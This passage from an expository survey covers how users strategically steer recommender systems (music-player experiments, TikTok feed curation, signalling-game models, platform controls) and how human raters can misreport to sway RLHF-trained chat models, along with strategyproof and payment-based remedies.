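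Frequent users of music services responded to the promise with 4.7 extra ratings, compared with 1.5 for other people. This fits the game, since frequent users probably have more to gain from good recommendations. Age made less difference than the researchers expected. Participants under 35 responded to the promise with more quick skips than older ones did, but both age groups rated more songs.

### What the ratings can't show

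The main measure is the total number of likes and dislikes. Participants gave more feedback when they thought it mattered, but those ratings could all have been honest. The measure also could not detect anyone hiding a real interest, as the strategic user does in the film example. The evidence of misleading ratings comes from what participants wrote afterwards. One wrote that "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm", explaining that they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they loved punk and wanted similar bands.

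The effect of promising recommendations is also less clear than it looks from the extra 3.6 ratings. People who expected recommendations spent about a quarter less time on each song, so they heard more songs in five minutes and could rate more of them. When Cen and colleagues counted ratings per song played, the promise had no statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level, while the message about likes still had a clear one. They think people sifted through songs faster to train the algorithm by giving it more feedback. That is plausible, but they had also told this group that the study tested music discovery, which might make anyone sample more songs.

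What people were told about the algorithm had no significant effect on their average listening time. Those told that listening time mattered varied it more from song to song, as they would if they were listening longer to their favourites and skipping the rest sooner. Those told that likes mattered varied it less. But neither difference was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

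The information changed the number of ratings by about as much in the half of the sample that was promised recommendations as in the half that was not. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the game, because someone who expects no recommendations has nothing to gain from sending the algorithm the right signal, so the information should have mattered most to people who expected them. The researchers suggest that people brought habits from services like Spotify, where they assume that likes affect their recommendations. If so, some of what the experiment measured was automatic behaviour that had once been strategic, much like that of the ultimatum game players who kept teaching an AI after the training had ended.

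### Did participants do what they thought the researchers wanted?

Participants who were told that the algorithm tracks likes may also have taken this as a hint and pressed "like" more often to help the researchers, without caring about future songs. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains their results.

They point out that each person saw only one version of the study's purpose, and so could not easily guess what the study was comparing. The promise also increased clicks on the player's other controls, such as pause and rewind, which the instructions never mentioned. This is their best argument, but a person could feel that a study of their own tastes calls for more active participation without knowing about the other version.

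Their second reason is that people who heard about listening time pressed "like" and "dislike" less often, although their instructions didn't mention those buttons. But a participant trying to help the researchers could easily infer that the buttons now mattered less. The researchers also cite changes in how much listening time varied, though they report that these changes were not significant after correction. Finally, they note that younger and older people responded differently to the promise. This is weak evidence, because people of different ages might also differ in how they try to please a researcher.

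The lack of an interaction makes it more believable that the information had an effect because people wanted to help, since those who expected no recommendations responded too. This matters less for the exogeneity assumption, because people gave the same pool of songs very different numbers of ratings depending on what they believed about the algorithm, whether they wanted better songs or wanted to help. A designer who wants to correct for the difference would need to know the motive, because someone who is only helping the researchers may behave differently at home.

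### How common is strategic behaviour?

The experiment compares group averages, so it cannot show how many users were strategic. For that, Cen and colleagues rely on a survey at the end, which asked whether people had changed how they interacted with songs across the sessions; 53% answered "probably" or "definitely". Some of these people had received neither the promise nor any new information, and may just have been getting used to the player. People who said they had not changed still rated 4.3 more songs if they expected recommendations, so the answers also leave out people who adapt without noticing.

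The survey then asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them, and gave examples of both. Participants described keeping several YouTube accounts, browsing in private mode, and clicking "like" on things they disliked to stay unpredictable. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% is a rough estimate because its standard deviation was 19 percentage points and the examples in the question may have prompted some people to say yes.

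Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) take the opposite view in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*. They expect users mostly to pick the option they like best, with some random noise, and write that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". They argue that people can't reason through a system as complex as a whole recommender, and that those who do try to influence one are often just supporting a favourite artist or creator. The paper is about research challenges and presents no data on this expectation.

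Part of the disagreement is over what "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues use it to mean anticipating how another agent will act or react. Under this definition, a listener who plays a mediocre track to get more songs by the same artist is planning rather than acting strategically, as long as they see the system as fixed or as working in their interest.

| Behaviour | In the game | For Boutilier and colleagues |
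|---|---|---|
| Liking a weak song to hear more by the artist | Strategic | Planning, if the user trusts the system |
| Avoiding items the system seems to be pushing for its own reasons | Strategic | Strategic |
| Playing an artist repeatedly to make them more popular | Not covered, as there is only one user | Strategic |

By this definition, nearly all the behavior in the music player experiment is planning, so the results don't contradict Boutilier and colleagues. But the distinction doesn't help much with inferring preferences, because a planned click on a mediocre track still leads to a wrong inference if the system is built to assume that people pick what they like best.

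We need other evidence for behaviour that both sides would call strategic, or that only Boutilier and colleagues would. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) surveyed 100 people in the United States in May 2025. Of these, 68 had interacted with content to shape their own recommendations, 62 had avoided interacting for the same reason, and 32 had tried to influence what other people see. Most of those who tried to influence others' recommendations by interacting wanted to promote creators or sources they liked or morally supported, which is the cooperative kind of strategic behaviour that Boutilier and colleagues had in mind. Those who did so by avoiding interaction had more varied reasons, such as keeping harmful content or politics from spreading.

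The sample is small, and the survey asked only whether people had ever done these things. Someone who once liked a fundraising video to help it spread counts the same as someone who clicks strategically every time. Boutilier and colleagues could therefore be roughly right that only a small share of clicks are strategic, even if Cen and colleagues are right that most people sometimes act strategically.

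Interviews give a better idea of what people do in practice. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They found a lot of deliberate clicking and skipping, which they called "intentional implicit feedback". People often skipped posts especially fast if they disliked them, or clicked on interesting ones to get more like them. These actions exaggerate a preference but don't reverse it. Li and colleagues also describe a user who skips videos she normally enjoys because her feed has become repetitive. A system that treated those skips as dislike would be wrong about her tastes. An interview study can't show whether exaggerated or misleading signals are more common.

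*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, a 2025 follow-up, compares what people report about strategic behaviour with the answers of their "digital twins", which are AI models built to answer as those people would. Like the surveys, it doesn't observe anyone using a recommender.

The closest field evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which describes a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the changed behaviour, and the effects on engagement outlasted the campaign. Behaviour prompted by a temporary event can therefore shape people's feeds on a real platform for much longer than the event lasts. However, the experiment did not test whether anyone was trying to influence the algorithm.

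None of these later studies repeats the key step of the music player experiment, which randomised what people believed about the algorithm while keeping the content the same. A platform could do this by telling random groups of users different, accurate facts about how it ranks posts, then comparing their reactions to a few randomly inserted posts. To separate planning from strategic behaviour in the narrower sense, it could also vary what it tells users about its own interests, such as whether it earns more from some posts than from others. If users who learn about those earnings avoid posts they would otherwise have clicked on, that would count as strategic even in Boutilier and colleagues' narrower sense.

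## TikTok users who curate their feeds

Many TikTok users try to steer their feeds through what they watch, skip and like. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, asked 100 of them how they do it. They then built a model in which this behaviour harms people with less common tastes, even though the platform's goals are exactly those of its users.

### The survey

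The researchers recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, in December 2022 and January 2023. More than 70% of the participants had used TikTok for over a year and about half used it daily, but the sample was older than TikTok users in general. Participants answered most questions in free text, and none of the questions used the word "strategize". They named kinds of video that TikTok often showed them and parts of their identity that it missed, and gave their best explanation for both. They then described what they would do differently if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing, and what they did to curate their feeds.

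Nearly 60% described doing something to influence future recommendations. For example, 21% deliberately watched the kinds of video they wanted to see again, and 17% relied on likes, follows and similar signals. Some of this would mislead a system that assumes users are naive. One person "liked" animal and comedy videos they didn't enjoy whenever their feed became too dark. Another watched videos from the "correct" categories to the end, whether or not they were interested, skipped those from the "wrong" categories, and made sure a "wrong" video was playing when they closed the app.

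However, the 60% includes people who simply like what they like and block what they don't, so it isn't the share of people who send misleading signals. The question was also leading, because asking "Which actions do you take to curate" the feed assumes that people take some. Not everyone the paper describes as hiding an interest was trying to influence the algorithm. One person had an "acute interest in religion" but preferred to pursue it somewhere less frivolous than TikTok, so a feed without religious videos may be just what this person wants.

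The question about a private mode gives a more cautious estimate. Of the 100 people, 59 would change nothing, and 14 of those explained that they didn't want to lose personalised recommendations. Another 28 would watch a wider range of videos. Ten of them were concerned about privacy and wanted to watch things they would rather not be associated with, such as embarrassing videos. Nine wanted to watch videos without clogging up their feeds, and another nine wanted to explore new topics. So about 18 people were avoiding or neglecting content at least partly because of what TikTok would recommend next.

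### Users' own theories

People who curate their feeds have to guess how the algorithm works, and researchers call these guesses folk theories. Many of the guesses in the survey were reasonable. Respondents thought that TikTok learned from likes, searches and watching to the end, and Netsafe's one-page guide to the app, *Control your scroll*, mentions all three. Other guesses were more doubtful. One respondent talked about topics in front of their phone to get them into the feed. Another opened, left and reopened a video without knowing whether this did anything.

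Haupt and colleagues also tested how people expect TikTok to link one topic with another. When asked which of three videos they would watch to get more sport, most people chose a beard-cutting tutorial over a make-up tutorial or a song performed in a historic venue. To see less make-up, most chose American football over dog training or a romantic comedy. More than half explained their choices by which videos are typically for men or for women, and about 20% mentioned other stereotypes. Each question offered only three options, none an obvious match, which probably encouraged this kind of reasoning. But if people steer their feeds this way, the tastes a platform infers will be more stereotyped than their real ones.

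### The signalling game

In the model, the platform first commits to a policy, a rule for choosing what to recommend based on a person's viewing record. It then shows a new user a mixture of content because it knows little about them, a stage called the "cold start". The user, who knows the policy, decides what to watch. Finally, the platform follows its policy to recommend one kind of content. The model is a signalling game because users choose what to watch during the cold start both for entertainment and to signal their tastes to the platform.

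Suppose a user likes a share θ of the videos of some kind and watches a share a of them. A liked video is worth 1, a disliked one costs 1, and skipping is worth nothing. If a is no larger than θ, the user can watch only videos they like, and gains a. If a is larger, they gain θ from the liked videos and lose a − θ on the rest. Both cases fit the formula

payoff per video shown = 2 × min(θ, a) − a

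which is highest when a = θ. A naive user's viewing therefore reveals their tastes exactly, apart from chance. A strategic user also considers the later recommendations, which are worth δ/(1 − δ) times the share of them that the user likes. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and the future matters more as it approaches 1.

The paper compares two equilibria, meaning situations in which each side's behaviour is the best reply to the other's, given what it believes:

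- In the Stackelberg equilibrium, the platform knows the true mix of tastes among its users and anticipates that they will act strategically. It commits to the policy that works best once users have responded to it.
- In the naive platform equilibrium, the platform takes viewing at face value. It believes that people like what they watch and picks the best policy for users with those tastes. The users, who are in fact strategic, respond to that policy, and their viewing matches what the platform already believes.

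The platform and the user have the same payoffs in both equilibria. Even so, Haupt and colleagues prove that if the future matters enough, the user's behaviour cannot be purely naive in the second equilibrium. The proof requires that the platform recommends at least two kinds of content, that nobody is indifferent between them, and that nobody likes all or none of the videos of any kind.

### A folk music fan's first two videos

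The paper's example of a majority and a minority doesn't quite work. Its formula makes the minority more than half of all users, and once minority users avoid mainstream content, they gain nothing by watching too much of their own. But a simpler game with different numbers produces both the avoidance and the excess watching.

Say that 80% of users are football fans and 20% are folk music fans. Both groups like half of all comedies, the mainstream content. Each group likes 90% of the videos about its own interest and none of the videos about the other's. A new user first sees a comedy, then either a football video or a folk video with equal probability. After that, the platform shows ten videos of one kind.

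Only folk fans watch a folk video, and nearly everyone who skips one is a football fan, so the platform recommends folk music to those who watch and football to those who skip. A folk fan who dislikes this particular folk video should watch it anyway. They lose 1 by watching it, but they then get ten folk videos worth 9 instead of ten football videos worth nothing. This is why minority users over-consume their own group's content.

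Football fans and folk fans like comedies equally, so watching one shouldn't help the platform tell them apart. But suppose folk fans have stopped watching comedies. Then anyone who watches a comedy and skips a football video must be a football fan who disliked that video, and the platform recommends football. Anyone who skips both must be a folk fan, because a football fan who had skipped the comedy would watch even a dull football video to avoid a feed of folk music.

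A folk fan sees a comedy they like, without knowing which video comes next. Watching it is worth 1 to them. If a folk video follows, they can still show that they like folk, but if a football video follows, they lose a feed worth 9. The average loss of 4.5 is greater than the gain of 1, so they skip the comedy. Every other folk fan reasons the same way, so the platform's rule stays accurate.

| Platform's rule | Folk fan's behaviour | First two videos | Next ten videos | Total |
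|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses comedies as evidence | Naive | 0.95 | 6.30 | 7.25 |
| Uses comedies as evidence | Strategic | 0.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Ignores comedies | Naive | 0.95 | 8.55 | 9.50 |
| Ignores comedies | Strategic | 0.90 | 9.00 | 9.90 |

The platform loses as well. When all users are strategic, their average payoff is 9.82 if the platform uses comedies as evidence and 9.90 if it ignores them. A platform that knew people's real tastes could commit to ignoring comedies, but a naive platform sees that folk fans never watch them and concludes that folk fans don't like comedies. If folk fans had kept watching comedies, the platform would have learned that comedies provide no evidence, and that situation would also have been stable.

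Folk fans still distort their viewing despite the shared goal, because a fan's choice is informative only when compared with other people's choices. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which the paper cites as a close relative of its model, one person teaches one robot. Here, each folk fan who gives up comedies makes watching them riskier for the other fans. Haupt and colleagues prove that when there are two groups, a user who distorts their viewing would do at least as well if the rest of their group behaved naively.

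The game assumes that users know the platform's policy, but the survey found that people guess. A folk fan might avoid comedies because she wrongly believes that watching them would lead TikTok to recommend less folk. If enough folk fans did this, a platform that learns from their viewing could come to treat watching comedies as a sign that someone isn't a folk fan, and recommend less folk to people who watch them, which would make the belief true.

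### Three remedies

The first remedy is to over-represent the minority. The platform adds copies of minority users' data before it trains its model, so that the model treats the group as larger than it is. Suppose some pattern of viewing is twice as common among folk fans as among football fans. With 20% folk fans, the chance that a person with this pattern is one of them is

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8) = 1/3

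so the platform would recommend football. If it counts folk fans as 40% of users, the figure rises to 57% and it recommends folk music. Folk fans then need less exaggerated behaviour to get what they want. But two-thirds of the people with this pattern are really football fans, and they now get the wrong feed. The paper accepts that the remedy can lower total welfare. It also assumes that the platform can tell which users belong to the minority, and that their data still contain some trace of their real tastes. In the comedy example, no folk fan watches comedies, and copying their records any number of times won't change that.

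The second remedy is an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform promises that watching certain content will not affect recommendations and shows users when the promise applies. In the example, an incognito mode for comedies raises a folk fan's payoff from 9.40 to 9.90. This works only if users believe the promise and the platform knows which content reveals little about people's tastes. The second condition is hard to meet with strategic users, since comedies look very revealing in the platform's own data. Restricting what a player can do can also create new equilibria, because a platform that gives up its best option may settle on a worse one that it would otherwise have rejected. Haupt and colleagues claim otherwise in arguing that such promises can never make matters worse.

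The third remedy is to change the first items that people see. If the second video were always about folk music, folk fans could always identify themselves and would have no reason to avoid comedies, so their payoff would rise to 10.30. But football fans would lose their chance of an early football video, and their payoff would fall from about 9.9 to 9.5. The average payoff would also fall, because there are four times as many football fans as folk fans. The paper describes this as a trade-off between quality (how much people like the first items) and informativeness (how well the items separate one group from another). The platform can improve both only if it finds items that are more revealing than the current ones and no less enjoyable, and it must find them before it knows anything about the new user.

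A platform could also stop personalising and show everyone mainstream content, so that users have no reason to strategise. In the paper's example, users lose little from this because everyone likes nearly all mainstream content. They lose more in the example with comedies, where ten comedies are worth 5 to each user, compared with 9 for the right feed.

### What platforms offer

Most of the controls that platforms offer today work differently from these remedies. Grover and Wang, who manage products at TikTok, describe an option that lets people see the feed as if they had just signed up, while keeping their filters and the accounts they follow. If the platform has mistaken a folk fan for a football fan, a reset like this gives that person another cold start. But it doesn't change the platform's policy, so they still have the same reasons to skip comedies. The reset may also be incomplete.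 A researcher told Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that refreshing deletes no data from TikTok's servers and that old topics come back after a while.

Topic settings let people state a preference instead of signalling it. TikTok introduced sliders for more than ten popular topics, along with filters that catch synonyms of up to 200 chosen keywords (*More ways to discover new content and creators you love*, 2025). The sliders change how often a topic appears but do not remove it. Instagram has a similar feature, Your Algorithm, and Hutchinson's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026) reports that it reached the main feed in June 2026. Some settings expire. Meta's *User Control* lists a 30-day "snooze" for suggested posts, and written requests on Threads, Meta's text-based network, last three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm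 around for three days*.

Haupt and colleagues think platforms can take explicit feedback of this kind at face value, because people don't have to give up a video they would enjoy in order to send it. With a folk music slider, a folk fan could ask for more folk music and still watch all the comedies they like. The argument is weaker for likes, since one person in the paper's own survey "liked" animal videos they didn't enjoy. Pressing a button takes less effort than sitting through a dull video, so it is also an easier way to mislead the platform. Topic settings are safer as long as the platform offers the right topics, since a user who wants more folk music then has no reason to ask for anything else.

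People also seem to use explicit and strategic feedback for different purposes. In Li and colleagues' interviews, they used explicit controls mainly to remove inappropriate content and make their feeds more relevant. When they wanted more variety, they tended to change what they clicked and skipped. A "not interested" button is poorly suited to someone who still likes a topic but has seen too much of it recently.

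Some users can now turn personalisation off. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). In December 2026, Instagram let teenagers in the United States opt out of its algorithm as part of Meta's settlement with state attorneys general (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*). These options remove the reason to strategise, but users have to give up all personalisation to use them. The incognito mode in the paper would ignore only the content that reveals little.

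### Whether the buttons work

A control can replace strategic viewing only if it works, and the evidence on this is mixed. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes an experiment with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added its own button to YouTube. When a volunteer pressed it to reject a video, the extension sent YouTube one of four signals, chosen at random for each person. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of recommendations of similar videos, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. Removing a video from the history is the closest of these to an incognito mode, although the user has to do it after watching.

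In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had automated accounts each watch 40 videos on one topic, such as atheist criticism of religion, and then repeatedly use a single method to get rid of that topic. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. None of the methods had much effect on the suggestions beside a video that was playing.

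The automated accounts pressed the button every time the topic appeared and did nothing else, so the 88% is closer to what a perfectly consistent user could achieve. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and may have kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected, so the 11% is closer to what people actually get. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 adults, 44% did not know the button existed and so could not benefit from it.

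In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on TikTok's mobile app. They trained automated accounts to show interest in a topic, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts to compare different responses from the same starting point. In a first test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for those that skipped them, and 4.75% for those that pressed "not interested", close to the level for an account with no history. Pressing the button outweighed viewing, since these last accounts had watched the cooking videos before pressing it.

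The researchers then ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and started watching videos about it again. The researchers counted a relapse if such an account was shown significantly more videos about the topic than one that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
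|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Automated accounts stick to one pattern of behavior more consistently than people do, and these accounts never began engaging with a new topic in place of the old one. The 14 people interviewed for *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (2025) had varying success in getting unwanted content off their TikTok feeds.

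*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that in official European Union audits, YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing a setting, while Meta's auditors checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach. Neither audit examined how people experience the controls.

It isn't clear that TikTok should prevent every relapse, because someone who marks betting videos "not interested" and later watches one may have changed their mind, or may have given in to an impulse they were using the button to resist. Trattner argues that when a person explicitly pauses or removes a topic, that choice should stay in force for the stated period unless they deliberately change it, whatever they watch in the meantime. This would protect people who gave in to an impulse, but people who changed their mind would have to find the setting again, and TikTok hides the "not interested" button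 in the share menu or behind a long press on the video.

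## Raters who misreport to steer a shared model

A TikTok user who misleads the algorithm mainly changes their own feed. But when a company trains one chat assistant on many people's ratings, each rater helps shape the model everyone gets, so a rater who wants something different from the others has a reason to misreport.

Suppose three raters want answers that are 2, 4 and 9 sentences long. If the developer asks each rater for their ideal length and takes the average, the answers will be 5 sentences long. But the third rater can report 21, which raises the average to (2 + 4 + 21) / 3 = 9, their ideal length. If the developer takes the median (the middle report), the length is 4, and it stays at 4 however far the third rater exaggerates. They can move the median only by reporting less than 4, which would make the answers even shorter. The median is strategyproof in this example, meaning that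 no rater can bring the length closer to their ideal by misreporting.

Limiting the range of reports doesn't stop raters from misreporting under the average. If reports must be between 0 and 10, the third rater reports 10, the first reports 0, and the second reports 2 to bring the average to 4. Nobody can now gain by changing their report. The answers are as long as they would be under the median, but all three reports are false.

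If a rater's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from their ideal length, the median does slightly worse than the honest average, with a total of 29 rather than 26. The manipulated average of 9 is far worse than either, with a total of 74.

### Misreporting through comparisons

In RLHF, raters usually choose between two answers rather than report their ideal one. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models k raters who are each given n pairs of answers to compare. Each answer has known features, such as length or formality, and a rater's utility for it is a weighted sum of those features. The algorithm learns from the comparisons and picks the answering policy that should give the raters the highest average utility.

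An honest rater chooses between answers according to the exponential choice model, using their true weights, while a strategic rater chooses as someone with different weights would. The strategic rater can therefore exaggerate a preference without reporting any numbers. With β = 1, a rater who prefers formal answers by one unit of utility picks them 73% of the time, and one who prefers them by three units picks them 95% of the time. If the first rater also picks formal answers 95% of the time, their preference will look as strong as the second's.

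In the paper's simplest example, one rater cares only about technical detail and another only about plain explanation. A mixed answer has half a unit of each, while a technical answer has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no plain explanation. The first rater pretends to dislike plain explanation as much as they like detail.

| | Mixed answer | Technical answer |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true utility | 0.50 | 0.75 |
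| First rater's reported utility | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's utility | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first rater misreports | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The misreport makes the algorithm choose the technical answer. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.50. A similar example shows that a rater can also gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off rater.

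A single rater can also do much more damage than this. Suppose ten raters value accuracy at 1 per unit, and an eleventh values only jokes, also at 1 per unit. One answer has 10 units of accuracy, so its total value is 100. The other has 0.1 units of jokes and 10.1 units of emoji, which nobody values. The eleventh rater claims to value emoji at 10 per unit, because the second answer has too few jokes for exaggerating a love of jokes to help. The second answer now appears to be worth 101, so the algorithm chooses it, although its true value is 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that one strategic rater can make the chosen policy almost arbitrarily bad.

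The emoji trick works only because the algorithm lets one rater claim to care ten times as much as anyone else. If it limited everyone to a strength of 1, the second answer would appear to be worth only 10.1. But such limits don't remove the incentive to misreport, as the example of the technical answer shows.

Both methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse track which rater made each comparison. Ordinary RLHF pools all the comparisons, but raters can manipulate it too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the usual reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores an answer by how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative.

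Suppose three raters rank answers A, B and C in that order, and two rank them B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A wins 8 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none. If the two raters who favor B claim to prefer C to A, A's total falls to 6 and B comes first with 7. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic once they understand the rule that combines their answers.

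### Where the trade-off comes from

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best policy's average utility, even with more data.

The proof treats answers as candidates in an election and raters as voters, so a strategyproof RLHF method becomes a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if voters may rank three or more candidates in any order, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must either always elect one particular voter's favourite or only ever elect one of two fixed candidates. By a related theorem, a strategyproof rule that does use chance must be a lottery over rules of these two types.

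Both types of rule can miss a good compromise. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and an eleventh answer is worth 0.99 to everyone, for a total of 9.9. A rule that follows one rater, whether fixed or drawn at random, chooses that rater's favourite, which has a total value of about 1. A rule that considers only two answers will usually leave out the compromise, especially if there are many possible answers. A method that finds it reliably has to consider how raters feel about their second choices, and raters can then gain by lying about those, as the first rater did about the mixed answer.

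The theorem describes the worst case, and the loss is smaller when raters mostly agree. A simple lottery can also reach the 1/k limit. If no answer has negative value to anyone, following the wishes of a randomly chosen rater gives each person at least 1/k of their highest possible utility.

The theorem doesn't apply to the median in the answer-length example because raters there can't rank the lengths in every possible order. For instance, a rater who wants 9 sentences is assumed to prefer 5 to 4.

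### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to many features by also assuming that the model can adjust the average level of each feature independently, so the achievable combinations form a hyperrectangle. The best policy for any set of weights then maximizes each feature with a positive weight and minimizes each feature with a negative one. Only the sign of a weight affects this policy, so raters can't gain by exaggerating its size.

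Their algorithm, the "pessimistic median", has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across raters, for every combination of weights within those margins.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly, it would be exactly strategyproof. With limited data, it might mistake a weak liking for a dislike, so a rater can gain a little by exaggerating. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that gain is at most

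κ × √(d / n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons. The coverage coefficient κ is small only if the rater's comparisons provide good information about every policy the model could end up with. If the rater has hardly ever compared answers that differ in politeness, for example, κ will be large. Guarantees for ordinary RLHF need good coverage of only the best policy, but a dishonest rater might push the model towards any policy.

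The average utility also falls short of the best policy's by at most about

√(d / k) + κ* × k × √(d / n)

where κ* measures how well the raters' comparisons cover the best policy. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each of them must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, so the developer needs eight times as much data in total.

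The first term also relies on a claim that the median weight approaches the average as the number of raters grows. That is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters slightly dislike safety warnings, with a weight of −1, and 40% strongly want them, with a weight of 4. The average weight is 1, so the best policy includes warnings, but the median stays at −1 no matter how many raters the developer adds.

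The box assumption is also hard to satisfy. It fails in the mixed-answer example, where getting more detail means giving up plain explanation, and real answers often involve such trade-offs. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, so it isn't clear how much worse the algorithm would perform when its assumptions are only roughly true. The algorithm also needs enough comparisons from each rater to estimate their weights separately, and someone who occasionally rates a chat answer won't provide them.

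### Raters with nothing to exaggerate

In a follow-up, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also assume that utility is a weighted sum of features. They prove that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof, meaning nobody gains by misreporting, if raters always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, and the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training.

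Under these conditions, the trained model has the same effect on each person, on average, as a lottery that settles every choice by picking a rater at random and following their vote. A false vote makes the lottery more likely to choose an answer that the rater likes less. A rater who honestly picks formal answers 73% of the time could still gain by picking them every time, but one who already picks them every time can't exaggerate any further.

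In the Borda example, raters never choose at random, yet two of them still gain by lying because the developer uses only the top-scoring answer. The fans of B therefore gain by pushing A below B. In the lottery, claiming to prefer C to A makes the model choose C over A more often, which they don't want. Real assistants probably fall between these two cases. Halpern and colleagues point out that training a model hard against a reward model can turn a small difference in scores into a large change in its answers, which brings it closer to the Borda example.

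Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a developer can build a strategyproof lottery over raters into a single model, without training a separate model for each person. In their setup, answers can harm people, so the lottery's worst-case loss is unbounded. The worst case arises when a few people care intensely about something and most others weakly want the opposite, much like the raters who want safety warnings.

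They then calculated the loss using real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 people. The lottery lost only a limited share of the best possible total in all four datasets, because such extreme conflicts did not arise. They treated the recorded choices as honest, so the results measure the loss from using a strategyproof rule, not how often people misreport.

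### Paying for honest feedback

Payments can remove the incentive to misreport without giving up the best policy. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the company maximises the groups' total value minus a penalty for changing the original model too much. Without payments, a group that sees some value in every answer, but likes some more than others, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer.

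Sun and colleagues use a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each group for the loss it causes the others. In the example of the mixed answer, an honest first rater pays nothing, because the second rater gets the mixed answer with or without the first rater's report. If the first rater lies, the second loses 0.50, so the first pays 0.50. The first rater is then left with 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 from the technical answer, less than the 0.50 they get by being honest.

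Experiments with Llama-2 7B, a small open language model, simulated groups that exaggerated their size or the strength of their preferences. Exaggerating got these groups a model they valued more, but the payments cancelled the gain.

A chat service lacks most of what this scheme needs. Its users don't pay according to their influence on the model, and they can't report a complete reward model with values in money. To calculate the payments exactly, the company must also train an extra model for each group, leaving that group out. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these extra runs early, but even short runs would be impractical with millions of individual raters.

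Peer prediction pays raters according to how their reports compare with other raters' reports. In the scheme from *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024), Ana compares answers A and B, Ben compares C and B, and Cat compares C and A. If Ana chooses A, she earns a bonus when Ben prefers C to B and pays a penalty when Cat prefers C to A. If Ana thinks A is better than B, she should expect Ben to choose C more often than Cat does, so choosing A earns her more on average.

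Chen and colleagues tested the payments on the sushi rankings of 249 people. Over 75% of them would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. But the scheme assumes that raters have similar tastes, so the researchers had picked people with similar backgrounds, all women aged 30 to 49. They warn that it may fail when preferences are polarised. It also assumes that raters care only about the payment, so it doesn't cover those who want to steer the model. Chat services that don't pay users for feedback can't use the scheme, because they have no payment to adjust.

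Other incentive schemes reward raters for accuracy, so they need questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a test in which 90 hired raters could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by answering hidden check questions correctly. The bonus encourages care, but a rater could answer the check questions correctly and still misreport on questions where people disagree.

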